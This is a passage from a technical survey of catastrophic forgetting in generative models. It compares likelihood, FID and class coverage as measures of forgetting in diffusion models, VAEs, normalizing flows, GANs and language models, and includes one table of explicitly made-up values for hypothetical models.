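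The benchmark scores the first seven sequences with FID. After each task, it averages the score over the tasks learned so far. The last of these averages is the average final quality, and the mean of all of them is the average incremental quality. The forgetting rate is the usual difference score, but it leaves out the last task, whose difference is always zero.

Zhang and colleagues ran twelve training methods, including joint training and a separate model for each task, and repeated most experiments with five class orders. Two of the methods, EWC and MAS, penalize changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. For diffusion models, the results include the average final FID.

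| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Flowers | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 5.6 | 30.2 | 48.8 | 28.0 | 47.3 |
| Separate model per task | 4.1 | 36.5 | 70.2 | 202.2 | 57.0 |
| Finetuning | 115.5 | 115.6 | 103.0 | 42.8 | 91.5 |
| Experience replay | 28.6 | 132.1 | 77.0 | 81.3 | 101.2 |
| Generative replay | 90.3 | 73.2 | 180.7 | 261.6 | – |
| EWC | 158.2 | 127.1 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 99.9 |
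| MAS | 137.3 | 124.3 | 213.1 | 282.5 | 130.2 |

No method for preventing forgetting works in every case, and penalty methods are often no better than finetuning. On cars, finetuning beats every method except joint training. Each car task has only about 600 images, and what the model learns from one task helps with the next. Training a separate model for each task prevents forgetting, but these models do terribly on cars because each has too little data.

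In Zając and colleagues' experiment, MAS behaves much like the L2 penalty on Fashion-MNIST. Its forgetting rate is within one FID point of zero on all seven sequences, but its final FID on cars is ten times that of joint training.

Measured forgetting depends on how the dataset is divided into tasks. When Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two tasks, finetuning ended with an average FID of 83.5, compared with 115.6 for five tasks and 153.3 for ten. Forgetting figures from different splits are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

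The CIFAR-10 table probably contains an error in its incremental average column. For C-LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each task, the table gives a final average of 60.1 and an incremental average of 173.4. With five tasks and no forgetting, the incremental average can be at most 2.28 times the final average, or 137. A rerun with 100 sampling steps gave 56.7.

The object sequence uses similarity scores from DINO and from CLIP, a network that matches images to text. With one training method, the model that used EWC scored almost as high after the last task as joint training did, with 80.1 against 80.3 on CLIP and 69.2 against 70.0 on DINO. But anyone who looked at its samples would have noticed that they had almost entirely lost the bear's colour and its blue hat.

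### Forgetting as a loss of self-consistency

Difference scores like CLoG's are conceptually flawed because they combine what a model loses with what it gains from later tasks that resemble the old ones. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition meant to isolate the loss. When a model trains on data it generated itself, it receives no new information, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they change, the training step has destroyed information.

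They call the size of that change the propensity to forget:

propensity after k steps = D(q, q*_k)

Here q is the model's current distribution over future data, and q*_k is the average distribution of many copies of the model, each trained for k steps on its own output. D is any suitable measure of the difference between q and q*_k. Sanati and colleagues prove that this difference is zero for a learner that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. It is generally not zero for a model trained by gradient descent.

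Their main test on a generative model was very small. They trained a shallow network to generate points from two interlocking crescents in a plane and compared samples using maximum mean discrepancy, the kind of distance that KID uses, for k up to 40. The propensity to forget was above zero and varied during training, even though the data distribution never changed. They also tested a sequence of tasks, where the score jumped when the task changed, but that model was a classifier. So they haven't shown that the measure predicts which old images a generative model will lose.

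The score also doesn't usually measure what a tester wants to know, because it describes how much a model tends to drift when it trains on its own samples, whereas a new task pushes the model in a particular direction. A model that never updates scores zero, even if it never learned anything.

Averaging over the copies can also hide forgetting. If half the copies produce only 1s and the other half only 2s, their pooled samples could match the original model's perfectly, even though every copy has lost a digit. This loss would show up under the full definition, which compares whole sequences of future samples, but not in a comparison of pooled single images, so it is worth scoring some copies individually.

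Sanati and colleagues also use the definition to explain why generative models deteriorate when they train on their own output. They call the explanation tautological, since any change in that situation is forgetting by definition. It doesn't specify how quickly the models deteriorate or which images they lose first.

### A worked diagnosis of three hypothetical models

The values below are made up for three hypothetical diffusion models, each of which learned the ten digits in five successive tasks of two digits and takes the task number as input. Class coverage is measured across all five tasks and compared with joint training. Every other metric is measured on task 1 and compared with the checkpoint saved just after task 1. Losses are given as ratios to that checkpoint's loss.

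| Made-up values | Reference | Model A: content lost, detail intact | Model B: detail lost, content intact | Model C: both kept, but overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPD, held-out images | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| FID | 6 | 75 | 80 | 16 |
| Class coverage (divergence) | 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Loss at timestep 50, held-out images | 1 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Loss at timestep 700, held-out images | 1 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
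| Loss at timestep 50, training images | 1 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 0.60 |

Neither FID nor BPD can distinguish all three models, because A and B have similar FIDs and B and C have similar BPDs. Model A has the best BPD but almost never generates a 0 or a 1, a failure that shows up in its class coverage and its loss at timestep 700. A useful follow-up is to add moderate noise to a real 0 and have the model denoise it. If the model recovers a clean 0, its low-noise steps still work on the old digits.

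Model B still generates the right digits, but they are blurred or speckled. The damage is at the low-noise steps, which account for most of the bits per dimension (BPD), so this failure is easy to detect from likelihood.

Model C's samples look good, and its FID is only moderately worse. But the two rows for timestep 50 show that its loss has fallen on the training images it kept for replay and risen on held-out ones. The next step is the nearest-neighbour check, which tests whether the model is reproducing the stored images.

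Some of these patterns have more evidence than others. Zając and colleagues measured A's pattern in finetuned models, except for class coverage, which they judged from the samples. They also measured C's pattern in equal-weight experience replay, where overfitting appeared at timestep 50 but not at timestep 700. They did not check whether the samples were copies.

Model B is the most speculative. It is based on the blurred but partly recognisable images that Masip and colleagues got from generative replay, and its BPD and losses are inferred from the blur. Their models covered the classes less well than B does, with a divergence of 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and 3.39 on Fashion-MNIST. Either those models had lost content as well as detail, or the classifier could no longer recognise their images.

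## Variational autoencoders, normalizing flows and adversarial networks

Likelihood can also be a misleading measure of forgetting in models that don't use diffusion, though the evidence varies by model family. *BooVAE* (2019), a paper on continual training of variational autoencoders (VAEs), reports both likelihood and sample quality after every task, and the two often disagree. The way normalizing flows compute likelihood makes a similar gap likely, but no study seems to have measured both in a flow trained on one task after another. GANs have no likelihood, so only their samples can reveal forgetting.

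Finetuning on new tasks degrades the samples of both VAEs and GANs. *Continual Learning* (2020) describes finetuning several generators on ten separate tasks, then training a classifier on each generator's samples and testing it on real images. Random guessing among the ten classes would be 10% accurate. On MNIST, the classifier reached 18% with samples from an ordinary GAN, 39% with samples from a VAE, and 12% with samples from class-conditional versions of either. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy was at most 21% with any generator. *Lifelong Generative Learning via Knowledge Reconstruction* (2022) reports that finetuning cut the accuracy of class-conditional samples from 100% to below 50%.

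### How a VAE can reconstruct what it no longer generates

A VAE has an encoder, which turns an image x into a distribution q(z | x) over short codes z, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. To generate a new image, the model draws a code from a distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian, and decodes it. The variational bound on an image's log-likelihood is

bound = average over q of [ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) || prior )

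The reconstruction term, log p(x | z), is high when the decoder can rebuild an image from that image's code. The KL term penalizes codes that the prior would rarely produce.

A variational autoencoder generates samples by decoding codes drawn from the prior, without using the encoder. Suppose that after training on new digits, the model can still encode and reconstruct each old digit, but almost every code drawn from the prior decodes to a new digit. The reconstruction term on old digits hardly changes, so any sign of forgetting must appear in the KL term.

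That sign can be small. When the KL term is averaged over a dataset, *BooVAE* splits it into two parts:

average KL term = average of KL( q(z | x) || q_all ) + KL( q_all || prior )

where q_all is the distribution of codes for the whole dataset. Let q_all describe the old digits, and suppose their codes all lie in a region that the prior reaches with probability w. Then KL(q_all || prior) is at least ln(1/w), and it can be exactly that. As with the mixture bound, old digits can become one sample in a million at a cost of 13.8 nats.

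For example, with a Gaussian prior, moving the centre of an image's code five standard deviations from the origin in one direction adds 5²/2 = 12.5 nats to the KL term, or 0.023 BPD for a 28 × 28 image. Only about one in 3.5 million draws from the prior lies that far out in that direction.

When a VAE trains on a new task, the KL term spreads the new images' codes over the prior, and the decoder learns to turn those codes into images from the new task. *Multiband VAE* (Deja, Wawrzyński and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three MNIST tasks. Even with replay and the task number as an input, a standard VAE at first turned some examples from earlier tasks into examples from the new one, and only later learned to separate them.

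### Gradual changes inside the network

Some evidence suggests that a VAE still processes images from earlier tasks fairly well after learning later ones. Masarczyk, Deja and Trzcinski (2021), in *On robustness of generative representations against catastrophic forgetting*, trained a classifier, a plain autoencoder and a VAE on the same five two-class tasks, with the same architecture except for the last layer. After each task, they trained a linear classifier on the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to distinguish that task's two classes. They then froze the linear classifier and kept testing it as the network learned later tasks, so any drop in accuracy came from changes in the activations.

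Accuracy on old tasks fell suddenly in the network trained to classify, towards the 50% expected from guessing. It stayed nearly level in the autoencoder and the VAE on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, averaging above 90% even though neither model had any protection against forgetting. The autoencoder forgot much more on CIFAR-10, but more steadily than the classifying network. A direct measure of similarity between old and new activations also declined gradually in the generative models, although the VAE's activations changed a lot during the first two tasks on the simpler datasets. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that generative representations are forgotten gradually.

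Their other experiment suggests that some of this stability has little to do with memory. They trained each network on only the first of five tasks, then fitted linear classifiers to its activations for all five. With the VAE, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 88.9% on MNIST and 94.2% on Fashion-MNIST. An encoder and decoder that preserve most of the information in any simple image will do well on old images whether or not they retain anything learned from them.

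The test also starts from real images, so it measures something close to reconstruction. The *BooVAE* supplement shows that a VAE's samples from earlier tasks can disappear much faster than its activations change.

### Likelihood and class coverage after each task

*BooVAE* uses ten tasks of one class each. After each task, it reports the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test images from all the classes so far, presumably in nats. It also measures class coverage as a divergence calculated from 1,000 generated images. Lower is better for both, and all figures are means over five runs.

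The printed formula for the divergence puts the desired frequencies first, but the experimenters probably put the generated ones first, because the reported values never exceed the natural log of the number of tasks. A value at that limit means every sample belongs to one class.

The table gives NLL and then divergence on MNIST for four of the methods. A coreset is a small random selection of earlier data, and the mixture prior replaces the single Gaussian with several. BooVAE also uses a mixture, but it adds components for each task so that the prior keeps matching the codes of all the data so far.

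| Tasks learned | Limit of divergence | Finetuning | Coreset | Mixture prior | BooVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 343.5, 0.69 | 108.6, 0.69 | 98.1, 0.00 | 96.1, 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 122.0, 1.04 | 106.9, 1.00 | 106.9, 0.00 | 101.3, 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 146.1, 1.33 | 121.8, 1.29 | 123.7, 0.00 | 111.9, 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 197.0, 1.57 | 138.1, 1.54 | 141.2, 0.24 | 121.0, 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 164.3, 1.68 | 135.8, 1.58 | 144.5, 0.51 | 120.8, 0.00 |
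| 7 | 1.95 | 205.2, 1.92 | 144.2, 1.82 | 161.9, 0.67 | 122.9, 0.00 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 213.2, 2.02 | 141.4, 1.91 | 168.7, 0.88 | 122.4, 0.03 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 171.0, 2.09 | 137.5, 1.90 | 163.3, 1.07 | 124.5, 0.08 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 186.8, 2.26 | 137.0, 2.09 | 180.1, 1.23 | 124.5, 0.11 |

After three tasks, the coreset model and the mixture-prior model have the same NLL, 106.9. Yet the mixture-prior model generates all three digits equally often, while the coreset model generates almost only one digit. By the tenth task, the coreset model has a much better NLL (137.0 against 180.1) but still has worse class coverage.

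The other datasets show the same kind of reversal. On notMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces, the coreset model ends with a better NLL than BooVAE (233.7 against 261.4) but a much worse divergence (1.22 against 0.20). On Fashion-MNIST, the final NLL is 799.9 with finetuning and 399.2 with EWC, but both models have a divergence of 2.24, close to the limit.

The gap between likelihood and sample quality has been measured in VAEs, though it looks different from the one in diffusion models. Plain finetuning noticeably worsens a VAE's likelihood, leaving its final NLL on MNIST 62 nats (0.11 BPD) worse than BooVAE's. This difference is close to the rise that Zając and colleagues measured in their finetuned diffusion model, but it is larger relative to the total NLL, which is only about 125 nats per image for BooVAE and roughly 1,100 for the diffusion model. Totals as low as BooVAE's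 suggest that the VAEs treated pixels as black or white, in which case imperceptible detail would contribute much less to the likelihood.

Even when forgetting visibly worsens the likelihood, the size of the change is a poor measure of how much the model has forgotten. On MNIST, the finetuned VAE's NLL fell from 343.5 to 122.0 when it learned a third digit, but almost all of its samples still came from one digit. On Fashion-MNIST, its NLL was 272.0 after five tasks, 507.8 after six, 276.5 after seven and 1,468 after eight. If the tasks follow the dataset's usual order, the NLL rose after sandals and sneakers and fell after shirts, which resemble most of the earlier clothes.

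Classifier errors also affect the class-coverage scores here. Combining BooVAE with variational continual learning, which also restrains parameter changes, improved the final NLL on MNIST from 124.5 to 112.7 but worsened the divergence from 0.11 to 0.74. According to the supplement, the divergence worsened because the samples were blurrier and the classifier mislabeled them more often. But blur can't explain the coreset result after two tasks, where the divergence was at its limit with a standard deviation of 0.00.

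### Multiband VAE

BooVAE changes the prior so that it still covers the codes from earlier tasks. Deja, Wawrzyński and colleagues keep a Gaussian prior and add a small network, the translator, between the code and the decoder. For each new task, they first train a separate VAE on the new data. The translator then maps a code and a task number to a shared space of codes, and one decoder turns points in that space into images. To preserve earlier tasks, they replay samples from a frozen copy of the translator and decoder.

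To generate an image, the model samples a task number uniformly at random and then a Gaussian code. Each task therefore gets an equal share of the samples, so new data can't displace old data from the prior, but the decoder can still forget how to generate images from earlier tasks.

The results cover sample quality only. On MNIST split into five two-class tasks, Multiband VAE had an average final FID of 24, with a precision of 94 and a recall of 97. FID was 120 for ordinary generative replay and 136 for EWC. In a harder sequence of ten tasks, where the same digits recur in uneven proportions, FID was 41 for Multiband VAE and 254 for generative replay. These FIDs use features from a small classifier trained on the dataset being tested, so they aren't comparable with the Inception-based ones elsewhere.

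Multiband VAE could not easily have reported a likelihood alongside sample quality, because the usual likelihood bound needs an encoder and only the translator and decoder carry over from one task to the next. Reporting both would require training a new encoder for the finished model, and the bound for an old task would then depend on how good that encoder was.

### A bound on likelihood under replay

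Ye and Bors (2025), in *Continual Unsupervised Generative Modeling*, derive a limit on how badly a VAE can score old data. They consider a VAE that learns each new task from a mix of new data and its own earlier samples. Their bound on the final model has the form

average NLL on real data from all tasks ≤ negative variational bound on the training mix + discrepancy + best achievable error + difference between the KL terms

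The discrepancy measures how far the training mix is from the real data. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of encoder–decoder functions the model could represent, between how much the two functions disagree on the real data and how much they disagree on the training mix. The best achievable error is the error that would remain even with well-chosen functions, and the last term is the gap between the average KL terms on the two sets of data.

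A good variational bound on the training mix therefore doesn't guarantee a good likelihood on the old data. If the replayed samples get worse with every task, the discrepancy between the mix and the old data grows, and the model can forget more. In plain finetuning, the training mix contains no old data, so by the same reasoning the discrepancy is as large as the difference between the old and new tasks.

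The inequality guarantees that if the earlier model's samples are close to the real old data, the next model's likelihood on that data can't be too low. But it doesn't limit how bad the samples can be when the likelihood is good, so it can't rule out the failures in the coreset results. It also gives only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, and a large bound doesn't prove that the negative log-likelihood has risen.

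The proof, which appears in the supplement to an earlier version, *Lifelong Generative Modelling Using Dynamic Expansion Graph Model* (Ye and Bors, 2022), also has a gap. It assumes that the loss obeys the triangle inequality, but the loss used is squared error, which does not. The squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. Squared error does obey the inequality if the right-hand side is doubled, so a version of the result with larger constants should hold. The qualitative conclusion probably holds too, but the proof doesn't establish the result's exact inequality for squared error.

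### Normalizing flows: exact likelihood, mostly local

A normalizing flow sends each image x through a chain of invertible layers to a code z of the same size. Its log-likelihood is exact:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log | det J |

where p(z) is usually a standard Gaussian density and J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x. The determinant measures how much the layers stretch the space around x. To sample, the flow draws z from the Gaussian and runs the layers backwards. Because of this invertibility, a flow can rebuild any image exactly from its own code (apart from rounding errors), even an image unlike anything it ever trained on. Reconstruction is no test of forgetting here.

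An exact likelihood removes the uncertainty about the gap between bound and likelihood, but it doesn't make the likelihood a good guide to what the flow generates. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a well-known flow, on several datasets and scored each model on images from others. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. All figures are in BPD:

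| Scored images | Trained on those images | Trained only on other images | That other model on its own test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.262 | 1.833 (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.958 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.057 | 2.389 (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 |

As in Kamkari and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on clothes assigns digits a higher likelihood than clothes. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same in VAEs and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Averaging five flows made no real difference. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports the same effect for flows that transform images continuously instead of in separate layers.

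These figures can be used to estimate roughly the effect of total forgetting. If a flow learns digits and then clothes, and the second stage erases every effect of the first, its BPD on digits should rise from 1.26 to about 1.83. That is a loss of about 310 nats per image, which anyone who kept the earlier score would notice. Someone who has only the final model would see digits scoring far better than clothes, and might conclude that it models digits very well. For house numbers followed by CIFAR-10, the rise would be only 0.33 BPD.

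The reverse order would probably make forgetting easier to see, since CIFAR-10 doesn't get the higher likelihood under a flow trained on SVHN.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain the scores by looking inside the layers. Glow and similar flows use coupling layers, which leave some of the pixels alone and change the rest:

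y = (x_change + t) × exp(s)

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged pixels. The log-determinant for the layer is the sum of the values of s, so training rewards large scales. But a large scale also makes the code large, which the Gaussian penalises, unless x_change + t is close to zero. The layer therefore achieves a high likelihood best by predicting the changed pixels accurately from the unchanged ones.

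If the prediction errors halve, the layer can double its scale without enlarging the code, which adds ln 2 nats of log-likelihood per changed pixel. In a 28 × 28 image with half its pixels changed, one layer would add roughly 392 × 0.693, or 272 nats. By the mixture bound, a flow could lose nearly all its samples of a class while its log-likelihood fell by only a few nats.

Neighbouring pixels in most images have similar values, so predicting a pixel from its neighbours requires little information about what the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST easily predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits. When they used masks that hide the whole top or bottom half of an image, the flow still reconstructed the hidden half of a digit in its later layers, because an earlier layer had encoded information about one half into the other. They conclude that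 flows mainly learn general-purpose transformations of images rather than features specific to the training set.

This also suggests that sequential finetuning would preserve much of a flow's likelihood on old data. That likelihood depends heavily on local predictions that also help on new images, so later training is unlikely to destroy them. This is an inference from flows trained on one dataset, and nobody has confirmed it by tracking a flow through several tasks.

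Nalisnick and colleagues favour a simpler explanation based on the variance of the data. Under some simplifying assumptions, they show that a flow whose layers stretch every image by the same amount must give SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, because the two have similar average pixel values and SVHN varies less. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood. Single-colour images had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 BPD under the CIFAR-10 model. The geometric account by Kamkari and colleagues is compatible with either explanation. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the fundamental cause as unresolved.

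A flow's codes may provide a test for forgetting that takes little compute. If a flow models some data well, the codes for that data should look like Gaussian noise. When Kirichenko and colleagues encoded a digit with a flow trained on images of clothing, the digit's outline was recognisable in the code. After finetuning a flow, one could encode images from earlier tasks and measure whether neighbouring values in the codes have become correlated. Earlier work used such correlations to detect unfamiliar data, but their value for detecting forgetting is untested.

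*DeCoFlow* (2026) takes the opposite view of how visible the damage is, arguing that forgetting is significantly more pronounced in models that estimate density. It trains flows to find defects in a changing range of manufactured products. To prevent forgetting, it freezes the main network and adds parameters for each task, 2.5% of the total. The two views can both be right, because defect detection depends on precise likelihoods and never needs a sample. The type of input may also matter. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows detect unfamiliar images better when they model high-level features from another network instead of raw pixels, and the likelihood of such a flow should also change more when the flow forgets.

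### Adversarial networks: only the samples can tell

Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their comparison because evaluating a GAN's likelihood is an open problem. The gap between likelihood and sample quality is therefore undefined for an ordinary GAN.

Sequential finetuning can train an unconditional GAN to stop generating old data. If the tasks are different sets of digits, for example, the generator still produces old digits at the start of a new task, while all the real examples are new ones. The discriminator learns to classify old digits as fake, and the generator then learns to stop making them. In a VAE or a flow, by contrast, the loss only omits the old data.

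*Memory Replay GANs* gives figures for a generator that takes a class label. It learned the ten digits one at a time, and a classifier trained on real digits then checked whether each generated image showed the requested digit:

| Accuracy on requested digits | After 5 digits | After 10 digits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, finetuning | 19.87% | 10.06% |
| MNIST, joint training | 97.66% | 96.92% |
| SVHN, finetuning | 19.35% | 10.10% |
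| SVHN, joint training | 85.30% | 84.82% |

These are almost exactly one in five and one in ten, as expected from a generator that draws the latest digit whatever label it gets. *Lifelong GAN* (2019) reports that a finetuned generator, given an old label, drew either images like those in the current task or something unrecognisable.

On larger images, different measures of sample quality can give conflicting results. *Memory Replay GANs* also covers a sequence of bedrooms, kitchens, churches and towers at 64 × 64 pixels. Finetuning ended with an FID of 110 and an accuracy of 15%. A generator that drew a perfect tower for every request would have scored 25%, so the finetuned one wasn't reliably drawing even the latest category. EWC had a worse FID of 178, but a classifier trained on its samples recognised 63% of real images, against 28% for finetuning.

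Forgetting in GANs can also build up slowly. *Piggyback GAN* (2021) reports results for Lifelong GAN, which includes protection against forgetting. Lifelong GAN's FID on a street-scene generation task still rose from 122.5 to 160.3 and then to 221.1 as the model learned other tasks.

### Forgetting within a single dataset, and mode collapse

A GAN can forget even if its training data never change. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, point out that the discriminator is trained to separate real data from the generator's current samples. This task changes whenever the generator does, and the discriminator is no longer trained on the fakes it learned to reject earlier. If the generator converges, successive tasks become the same. Otherwise, the discriminator may forget how to recognise old fakes, and the generator can produce them again.

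In one experiment, the real data were points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator's samples bunched together in one place, and the discriminator gave higher scores to points further from the bunch, whether or not those points were real. At step 3,500, the discriminator classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. Since its gradients pushed all the samples in the same direction, they moved around the circle together and never spread out. On MNIST, the discriminator's scores for a fixed set of old fakes fluctuated apparently at random, and the generated images kept changing from one shape to another.

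This bunching is an example of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few of the kinds of data it was trained on. According to Thanh-Tung and Tran, mode collapse and forgetting make each other worse. When the fakes sit in one small region, the discriminator can separate them from distant real data without learning what the real data look like, so it gives the generator no useful direction towards the missing kinds.

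Methods that reduce the discriminator's forgetting seem to help. Giving real images ten times the weight in the discriminator's loss raised the Inception Score, an older measure of sample quality where higher is better, from 2.05 to 3.38 on CIFAR-10, and reduced the standard deviation over ten runs from 0.91 to 0.08. But mode collapse also has other causes. One model in the same study collapsed mildly without forgetting, because its discriminator had overfitted to individual training images.

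The discriminator's score is therefore a bad substitute for the missing likelihood. If old images score low after later training, the generator may no longer produce them, or the discriminator may just no longer classify them as real. Classes missing from the samples are also ambiguous, because the generator may never have covered them or may already have been alternating between classes before the new task began. Samples from several checkpoints near the end of the earlier task would show whether either had happened.

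## Language models: loss on old text and the text they write

Unlike a GAN, a language model has an exact likelihood. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. The likelihood of a document is the product of these predictions, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_T | x_1, …, x_(T−1))

Researchers usually report either the loss per token, which is minus this sum divided by the number of tokens T, or the exponential of that loss, the perplexity. To score old text, they supply the true preceding tokens at every position. When the model writes, each token it samples becomes part of the input for the next one, so it must generate some old-style text itself before it can continue it.

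As a hypothetical example, suppose a model can open an answer in an old style or a new one, and finetuning lowers the probability of the old opening from 0.5 to 0.001. Suppose also that the first token determines the style, and that the model predicts the rest of an old document as well as before. The total loss on a document in the old style then rises by ln(0.5/0.001) = 6.2 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.006 nats per token, or a 0.6% rise in perplexity. Yet only about one in 1,000 answers would open in the old style, down from 500. This is the earlier mixture bound with the whole increase in loss on one token.

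In a 20-token answer, the same change adds 0.31 nats per token, which would be hard to miss. The loss on the first token rises from 0.7 to 6.9 nats whatever the answer's length, so plotting loss by position would reveal the problem. The effect on samples also depends on the sampler. If it always takes the likeliest token and there are only two possible openings, a fall in the old opening's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 removes it from every sample but raises the first-token loss by only 0.04 nats.

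Loss on old text is nevertheless a common measure of forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) defines forgetting as the increase in loss on pretraining data, which it treats as a proxy for general knowledge. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) similarly uses perplexity on a collection of web text, but notes that other factors may also reduce performance.

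*Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives some evidence on whether finetuning concentrates its changes at the start of a text. It compares next-token predictions on answers to competition mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the predictions differ most near the beginning of an answer, less in the middle, and slightly more again at the end. Individual answers vary widely, with large differences scattered throughout. The study concerns reinforcement learning, not forgetting, but it suggests that checking only the first token would miss some of the important choices.

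### Loss and generation measured on the same model

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest counterpart to the MNIST experiment in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each sentence starts as a single symbol and is expanded through four levels of rules, and each rule replaces a symbol with a pair of lower-level ones. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, and the finetuning text used only three of them.

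The share of deleted rules in the model's own sentences fell quickly from one half to nearly zero. Luo and colleagues also measured the loss on the last token of two kinds of old sentence:

- Where the whole sentence followed deleted rules, the loss rose as the model stopped generating them. Loss tracked behaviour well.
- Where the context followed deleted rules but the last token followed kept ones, the loss stayed close to the best achievable value. It rose only after orders of magnitude more training.

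The model could therefore still predict the old expressions well long after it had stopped generating them. The first result differs from the arithmetic example, probably because finetuning removed half the choices at every level, which affects predictions throughout a sentence, not just at its start.

The same pattern appeared with real languages. Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on passages in English or French, then on English alone. The model almost stopped producing French well before step 100, and its loss on French text rose quickly. Its loss on English text that followed French context rose later, so tracking only that loss would have missed the disappearance of French from the output. English and Turkish gave a similar result. In two larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the separation appeared only in limited cases.

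### Choosing an answer and writing one

Standard benchmarks offer a rougher comparison. Some list possible answers and check which one the model ranks highest, while others require it to write a response. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use or bar-exam questions. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on the tests that required a written response and by 3 to 8 points on the fixed-answer tests.

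Their tool-use results show that the damage was uneven and that much of it was avoidable. The first four benchmarks below have fixed answers, and the last two require written ones.

| Score, % | Before | After, low learning rate | After, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (new task) | 41.2 | 66.3 | 67.4 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.8 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| WinoGrande, pronouns | 71.0 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
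| HellaSwag, common sense | 62.0 | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| TruthfulQA, factual accuracy | 47.9 | 45.7 | 36.1 |
| HumanEval, writing code | 64.0 | 61.2 | 47.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 73.3 | 69.9 | 40.1 |

With the high learning rate, the model lost about one point on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and 33 on IFEval, which requires written responses. But TruthfulQA also dropped by 12 points, so the losses don't divide cleanly by format. The two formats also test different abilities, so the gap can't be attributed to writing alone. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to separate lost knowledge from difficulty in expressing it.

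The low-rate run, which also used smaller batches, was only one point worse on the new task. Joshi and colleagues tested the new task's loss and the distance the parameters moved as warning signs, but neither noticeably distinguished the harmful settings from the harmless ones, so old abilities have to be tested directly.

### Abilities that come back

A language model can fail an old test while retaining most of the knowledge needed to pass it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a model whose accuracy on the first token of old answers fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new task. Retraining the model on half of the old data at that point brought its accuracy on complete answers back to nearly 100%. The same retraining at the end of the new task brought it to 96%. A model that had lost the tested facts would have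 scored near zero.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a model partly recovered old facts without retraining on them. They trained a transformer on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people. The first group's birthplaces, employers and other attributes came from one half of the possible answers, and the second group's came from the other half. They then finetuned the model on 500 new people whose attributes all came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined.

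Palit and colleagues argue that finetuning first moves the network's internal states in a common direction. This raises the scores of answers in the new people's half, so they outscore the first group's answers even though the information that distinguishes the first group's answers survives. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the common shift interferes with them and training partly reverses it. To test this, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in output scores from every old fact about a given attribute. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

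They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, on 422 facts it knew before finetuning. Recall of these facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes. It never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, perhaps because a product's type hints at its maker and so the common shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the largest single component from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts but somewhat reduced recall of the new ones, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

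Finetuning therefore hid these facts rather than erasing them, but they are still missing for a user who can't retrain the model or edit its weights. Lost abilities also become harder to recover as training continues. When Luo and colleagues put French back into the training data early on, their model recovered it immediately, but after the slower internal changes had begun, relearning was much weaker. The time before the model stopped writing in the old way was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time before the internal changes was inversely proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore delay the first about threefold and the second about ninefold.

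### Replaying text that the model wrote

Since a language model can write text resembling its training data, a frozen copy can supply the text for replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a weighted replay loss to the loss on the new text, as Zając and colleagues did for images, and call the weight λ. They compare two forms of the replay loss: the ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text, and the KL divergence from the frozen model's next-token predictions to the new model's, which penalises any change in those predictions.

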